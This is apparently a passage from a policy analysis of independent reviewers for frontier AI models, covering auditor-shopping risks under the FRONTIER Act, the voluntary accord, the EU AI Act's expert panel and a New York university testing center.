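The critics' best evidence is the pollution audits in Gujarat, where certification and rotation did not keep auditors honest while the plants paid them. FRONTIER Act reviewers would differ in some ways, since they would report directly to the government and a bad failure could put them out of business. But neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires rotation, so in that respect their rules are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat.

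A shortage of reviewers would limit shopping among them at first, because a developer would have little choice if only two IVOs could do the work and both were busy. The risk would grow as more organizations entered the market, which supporters of competition want, so it is important to settle the rules on changing reviewers early. The FRONTIER Act contains no such rules. US public companies must disclose when they replace their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with it. A similar rule for AI developers would let the GAO and the public see whether developers were replacing reviewers after critical reports.

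The Commerce Department could also use its power to order extra assessments. It could require a different IVO to repeat part of the work, so that a lenient reviewer would risk being contradicted. If the department chose that IVO itself, the developer would not control who did the second review, even without a pooled fund. The bill does not require such orders, however, and a busy department might issue very few.

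### Review under the voluntary accord

The voluntary accord backed by the White House relies on developers even more than these laws do. Companies choose and pay their evaluators, who do not need an official license, and a company can withdraw.

The accord can still produce useful work, as OpenAI's pilot with four respected organizations may show. The accord could also let developers and evaluators try out arrangements before legislators make any compulsory. But a mandate matters more for developers that would otherwise hire a weak evaluator or none, and they probably need outside review more than the companies that choose good evaluators voluntarily.

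### Publicly funded testing

Publicly funded evaluators don't need to please the developers they test. The European Union has set up a scientific panel of independent experts under its AI Act and appointed 60 people to it in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model and, if the developer refuses, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not choose the expert, so the expert lacks the usual reason to be lenient. The panel's 60 experts are far fewer than the hundreds of full-time staff that Stein and colleagues thought a public auditing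 body would need, so the panel is better suited to investigating particular concerns than to testing every new release.

New York supports a center for independent AI research at Binghamton University. A university center would not depend on developers for income, but it would depend on the state's budget and might struggle to match AI companies' salaries. It would need a right of access to test unreleased models, which the RAISE Act does not give even to the state's own AI office. Unless another law provides one, the center would have to ask developers for permission or test only the models that any customer can use.
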